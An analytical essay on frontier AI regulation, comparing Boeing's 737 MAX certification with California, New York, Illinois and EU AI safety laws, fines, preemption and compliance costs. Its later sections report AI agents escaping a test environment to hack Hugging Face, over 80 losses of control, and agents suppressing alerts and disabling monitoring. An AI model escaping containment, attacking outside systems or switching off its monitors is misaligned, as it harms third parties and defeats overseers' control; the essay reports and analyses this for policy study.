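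In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, wrote to warn the head of the 737 programme that production pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Pierson testified that when he suggested stopping production, as the military would, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

After the door plug failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit went beyond a safety floor because it directly restricted how fast planes could be built, though only for one company.

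The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks, so the agency can compare Boeing's decisions with its own.

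That same month the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door plug failure. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The law already banned such interference, but evidently didn't end the pressure. The proposed fines are also small beside the $12–15 million that Moody's estimated Boeing made on each MAX before the crashes.

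### What one aircraft can prove

The MAX shows that a safety floor with compulsory approval before sale can fail, even in an industry with long experience of regulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Investigators spent years on the MAX because it crashed, and they didn't give the same attention to aircraft that manufacturers certified under similar pressure without a disaster. Delegation may have caused problems in some of those too, or it may have worked well.

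The wider safety record supports delegation to some extent. Between 2010 and 2018 American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights, even though manufacturers were already doing most of the certification work on their aircraft. But that figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 deaths in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. It also reflects many older designs whose faults engineers had found and fixed over decades, which makes it weaker evidence of how well the FAA examined new ones.

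The case also can't show what a third large manufacturer would have changed. Another competitor might have increased the pressure on Boeing's schedule, or given airlines another supplier to turn to when they doubted an aircraft. The case doesn't show that the safety floor was useless either, since nobody knows how many unsafe designs manufacturers abandoned because they expected the FAA to reject them.

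## What do current AI safety laws require?

Frontier AI developers don't need government approval to release a model in the United States or the European Union, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval before it could sell the 737 MAX. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure, while the EU's AI Act also requires companies to test their most powerful models and reduce the risks.

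*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three state laws. The laws apply to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year.

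The state laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

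The EU's strictest duties for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the EU threshold to the group.

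| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | Kind of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ | |
| Revenue, for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum | |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Only in the voluntary Code of Practice | Disclosure |
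| Testing | Describe methods, summarize results | Describe methods, summarize results | Describe methods, summarize results | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Disclosure in the states, conduct in the EU |
| Security | Describe practices | Describe practices | Describe practices | "Adequate" protection | Disclosure in the states, conduct in the EU |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | Disclosure |
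| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | None in the Act, outside evaluators in the Code | Conduct |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency, Attorney General | European Commission | |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | |
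| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit in January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | |

### What the states require

*California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, a mandatory test or a security standard, so a company with poor security could comply by describing its security accurately.

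When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. This duty covers models that the company never sells, but a company that carries out few assessments will have little to send.

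The incident reporting rules are narrow. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. If a spy copied a leading model's weights and no such harm followed, the developer would not have to report it. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.

One other category, which has no such condition, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test, might or might not qualify, and the developer would decide first. A shorter deadline won't help much if the definition excludes the most informative incidents. In September 2026 the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)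 called for recommendations on widening the definition to cover "recently reported incidents".

All three states forbid developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois also forbid them from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. These rules mainly make disclosure more reliable and don't require a safer model. The fines for breaking the reporting and honesty rules apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but would not face those fines for failing to do so.

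The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was stronger than the final law because it banned unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to change it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

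The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and contains no ban on release. New York therefore replaced a conduct floor with a disclosure floor before the law took effect. The act does require a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting requirements, so the state can demand more information without a new law.

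### What Illinois adds, and when

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

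The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has two starting dates. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Incident reporting also starts then, because the act gives it no later date. The framework and the annual audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028.

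It is less clear when developers must start publishing reports with new models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028, but the act doesn't delay the reports. McDermott may have chosen that date because part of each large developer's report would describe assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. The uncertainty matters little in practice, because companies covered by California's law already have to publish both the framework and the reports. The audit is the only major safety duty that companies get another year to prepare for.

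Auditors must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, just as New York drivers choose who tests their cars' emissions. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and security details.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the disclosure section of the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. The audit requirement is therefore a conduct rule that helps enforce a disclosure floor. It makes it harder for a company to misrepresent its safety work, but a company with low standards can still get a good report.

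### How two companies can comply at different levels of safety

Suppose that Company A's framework requires it to delay any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while Company B's framework requires it only to "consider further safeguards" in that case. If both companies build such a model, A has to wait or break the law, but B can consider more safeguards, decide against them and release its model without breaking the law.

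The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for promising eight weeks of testing and doing six, but not for promising four and doing four. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded already used phrases such as "may consider", and a legal duty to follow such promises adds little.

A can also lower its standard. All three state laws allow a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need the state's approval, and the laws don't set a standard for the justification. A could weaken its framework, release its model and publish the weaker framework up to 30 days later, although its report on the model would have to describe its risk assessment at the time of release.

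Competition can therefore still reduce safety under a disclosure floor, because each developer writes its own minimum and can rewrite it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a legal minimum helps because the second team can't go below it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, which shows that even a company known for its safety work will revise its framework while competing.

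Disclosure may still help rivals coordinate on high safety standards. A voluntary pact is hard to keep when companies can cheat in secret. These laws make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework, and they require it to announce a weaker standard within a month. Rivals can then see changes to its written standards, but not its internal risk assessments, which go to the states in confidence. If they see a competitor lower its standards, they may also lower their own.

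### How far the EU goes beyond disclosure

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Honestly disclosing weak precautions does not satisfy these duties.

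The company still has a lot of freedom, because "adequate" has no numerical threshold. But here the Commission can disagree with the company's judgement. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and call for better safeguards. In a serious case, it can tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the company if it refuses. The reference to the state of the art could also raise standards over time, because once one company uses a better test, it is harder for others to defend a worse one.

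The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and proceed only if the model stays within that level. They give the Commission the framework and a report on each model.

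Signatories to the Code must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured.

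As under the state laws, each signatory still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and could set its limit too high. This weakness is milder here because the company would have to defend its limit to a regulator who can reject it. How much this raises safety depends on whether the Commission has enough staff and is willing to challenge developers.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies covered by Article 55 of the Act must comply with it whether or not they sign the Code, but those that don't sign have to show the Commission by other means that they comply.

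The EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model developers began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, while the state laws also require risk summaries for models used only inside the company.

### How large are the fines?

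A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the states' threshold, could pay up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost it up to 0.6%. These percentages are smaller for larger companies because the state limits are fixed.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of a year's sales. The EU's maximum fine, at 3% of revenue, would be $600 million. A state would have to prove 200 repeat violations to reach the same amount. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, the EU maximum would be over $12 billion.

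The acts don't explain how to count violations, so a long breach might lead to several fines. New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty of only $1,000 for failing to file the statement about owners and contacts. In every state, the attorney general must sue to collect the larger fines, and their size depends on how serious the violation was.

The deterrent fine calculated earlier was $16 billion, assuming five rivals, a $10 billion prize and a one-in-two chance of detection. The state fines are thousands of times smaller. Even the EU's maximum would be too low for the $20 billion company, so the Commission's power to take a model off the market probably matters more than its fines. State fines may still deter a company from skipping a report, because a report costs little to write, but they are much too small to stop it from rushing a valuable model.

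### Do different state laws make competition unfair?

A developer that operates nationwide has to follow all three state laws. If it has an incident, it will probably prepare a report within 72 hours and send California the same facts. The different deadlines add paperwork but don't favour one large developer over another, because each faces the same laws. The differences that matter for a race are between the companies' own frameworks.

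Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent rules could burden small businesses in particular (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example is laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but they don't involve frontier safety. The three frontier laws share nearly all their definitions and exempt smaller companies from most duties.

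The state laws also allow for a federal standard. California and New York let regulators accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident report in place of their own, though New York still requires a copy. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they also require an audit at least equivalent to its own. Congress could therefore simplify reporting without overriding the state laws.

### The federal effort to override state laws

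Congress has repeatedly considered pre-empting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds.

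The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement claiming that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, but an executive order alone doesn't repeal it.

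The federal government can still discourage a state from passing a law. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason it failed.

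In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

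Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers above the states' 10²⁶ threshold and would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. If Congress set weak federal rules and barred states from going further, every developer would face the same standard, but it could be too low to improve safety.

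On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override state laws only where they are weaker. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

It may be hard to decide whether a state or federal law is stronger. Suppose a state law requires reports within 72 hours, but only for incidents that injure someone, while a federal law allows five days but also covers the theft of model weights. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing each duty separately or by letting both rules stand.

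### Proposals for a conduct floor

California has two new laws on outside checks, and Newsom's September order set deadlines for carrying them out. By 1 May 2027, a state agency must publish the criteria for the independent verification organizations created by SB 813. The deadline for the register of AI auditors under AB 1405 appears to be 1 December 2027. California will still not require audits at that point, whereas Illinois will require them without having a register of auditors.

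In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether large developers should have to host evaluators in their laboratories, have their frameworks independently verified and build a "kill switch" for their models. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency.

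These changes would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply by following its own lax rules. The state would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Such a cap would apply to all developers and address the kind of racing that a safety floor does not restrict.

Several parts of the California proposal address auditors' independence. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license auditors and consider assigning their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. An employee of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The proposal would also shorten California's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

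Another recommendation would fund a public computing project through a surcharge on auditors' fees. This could work against the rest of the plan, because a more thorough audit would carry a larger surcharge. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise money without making thorough audits more expensive.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and any that pass in 2027 will go to the next governor, Xavier Becerra.

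Anthropic's proposed federal law would also regulate conduct, through third-party testing. It would close a gap in the state laws, under which a company could spend billions on a frontier model before it had enough revenue to face the main duties. Under the proposal, a large AI research budget would be enough to meet the financial threshold.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. How this power would affect a race between developers depends on who bears the burden of proof. Inconclusive tests benefit the developer if officials must prove that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe, but they delay the release if the developer must show that the model is safe enough, as a drug company must. A narrow standard for blocking would stop only the most plainly dangerous models, and companies could still compete by taking smaller risks.

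The SAFE AI Act goes further than Anthropic's proposal because it also includes a common rule. It is more likely to pass than it was before the November elections, but a strict law would still need support from both parties. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate total is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and both totals are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

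## Have these laws changed what AI developers do?

By the start of December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission's power to fine AI developers had been in force for four. The laws have had some effect on what companies publish. There is much less evidence that companies now build or test models more safely. The year's best-known safety failure, a break-in by OpenAI's agents, happened while SB 53 was in force.

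### Did the weak frameworks get stronger?

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting, OpenAI assesses each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It assigns each risk a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

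OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the basis of its approach. The newer document explains how the company's practices match what regulators require. The laws therefore seem to have changed OpenAI's paperwork more than how it works.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI didn't follow the new document. According to Capital, the group found no published risk levels for GPT-5.6 (either the June preview or the July release) or for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. OpenAI says it complies with the law.

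The group had made a similar accusation in February, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cyber risk, without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards in fewer cases than the group thought, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

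Neither accusation has led to publicly known enforcement action, so no court has ruled on which reading is right. Both disputes are about what OpenAI's own rules mean. If regulators accept the developer's reading whenever the wording is unclear, vague frameworks will carry the least legal risk for developers. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and California could treat safety frameworks the same way.

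An effective floor should raise the weakest frameworks most. Stelling and colleagues graded developers' frameworks in 2025, before SB 53, and grading the 2026 versions against the same criteria would show whether the lowest scores had risen. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would be misleading on its own, because it also narrows when a leader weakens its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

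Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to SB 53. If the law had no effect and each of six developers was equally likely to improve or weaken its framework, there would still be an 11% chance that at least five improved. Developers also copy one another, which makes a shared trend more likely even if the law has no effect.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment it believed was isolated. AI agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents took part.

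The table shows who learned what and when. The dates up to 20 July come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. The date of OpenAI's announcement comes from the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
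| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents |
| About 1 October | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

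OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it. A reporting deadline can't help with an incident that the developer hasn't noticed. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but according to Mondaq, the law doesn't define "discover". If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident two weeks before then, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach, so the deadline probably didn't prompt the announcement.

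OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to the state, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check who has filed one. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but without naming companies.

Other incidents took longer to come out. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The press reported it in September.

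OpenAI also told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number became public through the state's lawsuit, not through a report required by SB 53.

A conduct floor might have addressed the cause of the break-in. In the August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure and isolated. A law could require a developer to have someone check this before testing a dangerous model, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to describe its practices.

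Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for attacks on third parties during training and testing. The company also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. The same duties would have applied to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into three outside organizations during tests.

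A law that requires monitoring would need a separate standard for it. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Without such a standard, a developer could comply by using a monitoring system that its models can disable.

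### What is California suing OpenAI for?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's main allegations, which have not been proven in court, are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how safely it worked, and obstructed the state's investigation.

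The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, any safety floor that depends on what developers tell officials could have the same problem, and an inspector who has to sue for records will usually be too late to stop a release.

The complaint's cover page names two legal bases. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the part of the Civil Code that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the cover page nor *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes the claims in detail, lists SB 53.

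SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the internal policies that the complaint says OpenAI broke may not be part of that framework. To win under SB 53, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a published promise, made a false statement about catastrophic risk or failed to report an incident that fits the law's narrow definition. The older laws are broader. They also let a judge order a company to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 punishes these breaches with fines.

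SB 53 could still help such cases indirectly by requiring developers to publish more about their safety practices, which gives prosecutors more statements to compare with the developers' conduct. This also gives developers' lawyers another reason to keep those statements vague.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, which may matter more than either sum, but Vinyas finds this request somewhat vague. Garrett Baker, replying to the post, doubts that the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before trial.

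The case also deals with an externality. California's suit, as Vinyas notes, is about the owners of the computer systems that the agents attacked and about the public at large, while most other state suits against OpenAI treat ChatGPT's users as the victims.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the claims. When Bonta described the case in his newsletter on 22 November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no new step in the case.

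Pusateri's complaint has some force if the aim is to restrain a race, because an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI and leave its rivals free to move faster. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits brought a single case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law.

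California blames the break-in on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That resembles the racing effect, but a monopolist can also want to grow quickly. To show that competition was responsible, the state would need evidence that OpenAI's managers accepted weaker safeguards because they feared a rival. Investigators found that kind of evidence in Boeing's records.

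### Why did developers pause in 2026?

Several developers slowed down after the break-in. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September after further incidents. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

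Legal duty is the weakest explanation on its own. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to pause unless it has committed to pausing in its framework. In the EU, the Commission had only just gained the power to fine developers, and a request for information would only open an inquiry. OpenAI may have had a further duty. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California when it restructured in 2025. That agreement, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, wouldn't explain why Anthropic paused too.

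Fear of liability fits the timing better. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks before it announced the August pause, and companies could expect lawsuits long before November. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. The nonprofits' case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Anthropic's warning to investors that month that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm a catastrophe could do. Fear of lawsuits may therefore make developers careful about break-ins but not careful enough about catastrophes.

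Public pressure also grew after July, as employees called for a slowdown and the press reported a series of incidents. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' own judgment, because a serious incident both attracts public attention and worries company leaders.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that companies' own judgment explains their caution. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it in internal tests. A model like that is also a poor product, and California alleges that OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's own infrastructure, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to be careful.

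OpenAI's records of the 80 or more losses of control could help separate these explanations. Researchers would need to know how serious each incident was, when it became public and what the company did next. If OpenAI paused after serious incidents that nobody outside knew about, its own judgment probably mattered most. If it paused only after equally serious incidents that reached the press, public pressure or fear of liability would be the more likely reason. Dated legal advice and meeting minutes could show whether managers were worried about a lawsuit, a clause in their framework or the model itself. Some of these documents may come out in the California case, since each side can demand evidence from the other before trial.

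### Why one year can't test neutralization

Even if researchers could prove that SB 53 caused a pause, this would show only that the law lowered the level of risk. To test neutralization, they would have to compare how much risk rises with the number of developers, with and without a floor. That requires four observations (few and many developers, each with and without a floor), and only two are available from the AI industry.

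| | Few frontier developers | Several frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Without SB 53 | Missing | 2025 |
| With SB 53 | Missing | 2026 |

Comparing the two years is also difficult because so much else changed. Models became much more capable, developers gave agents more freedom, and six companies signed the White House accord. Better reporting can also make a successful law look like a failure. If the true number of incidents fell from 100 to 50 while the share that became public rose from 20% to 80%, the public would hear of 40 incidents instead of 20.

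Comparing states won't clearly show the effects of the New York and Illinois laws once they are in force, because a developer that sells one model across the country is unlikely to train it more safely for New York than for Texas. Comparing developers just above and just below the revenue threshold would be more promising if there were enough of them.

Researchers could instead compare parts of the AI market that have different numbers of rivals, as Becker and Milbourn did with industries that issue bonds. The market for coding tools might have six serious competitors, and the market for biology tools only two. But a frontier developer usually sells the same general model in both markets, so competitive pressure in coding could lower the model's safety in biology.

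## Do compliance costs reduce the number of developers?

A safety floor can change the number of developers as well as how they behave, because obeying the law costs money. Much of that cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with a company's sales. A developer needs one safety framework, one team to report incidents and one yearly audit, whether it has a million customers or a billion.

Suppose compliance takes 40 specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, or $20 million in total. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but about 0.03% for one that takes in $65 billion. The larger company would probably spend more because it has more models to test, but it is unlikely to spend 130 times as much.

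### When a cost keeps firms out

A firm has a reason to enter a market if it can expect to earn back the cost of entry. In an invented example, entry costs $4.5 billion, and each of n competing firms earns 500/(n + 1)² billion dollars, a formula from a standard model in which firms choose how much to sell. Nine firms would each earn $5 billion, which covers the cost, but ten would each earn about $4.1 billion, so the tenth stays out.

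| Compliance cost per firm | Firms that enter | Profit of each firm after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.31 |

A compliance cost of 0.1 is too small to change the number of firms, but a cost of 2 reduces it from nine to seven. Those seven earn more than they did without the law, even after paying to comply, because they have fewer rivals. An expensive rule can therefore benefit the firms that remain, but it doesn't always. With a cost of 1.6, eight firms would enter and each would keep only 0.07, less than without the law.

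The effect also depends on when the law is introduced. A firm that has already spent 4.5 to enter can't get the money back, so it will stay as long as its earnings cover the compliance cost. If the law took effect after nine firms had entered, none would leave even at a compliance cost of 2. Frontier developers are less protected, because each new generation of models requires another large investment and another decision about whether to continue.

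### What a minimum standard does to competition

In a 1979 paper on legal minimums for quality, Leland considered markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers then pay a price that reflects average quality, so the best sellers earn too little and leave. A minimum standard can help by removing the worst sellers. But Leland found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because a high standard keeps out competitors and lets the remaining sellers charge more. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society, but disputed Leland's claim that such markets generally supply too little quality.

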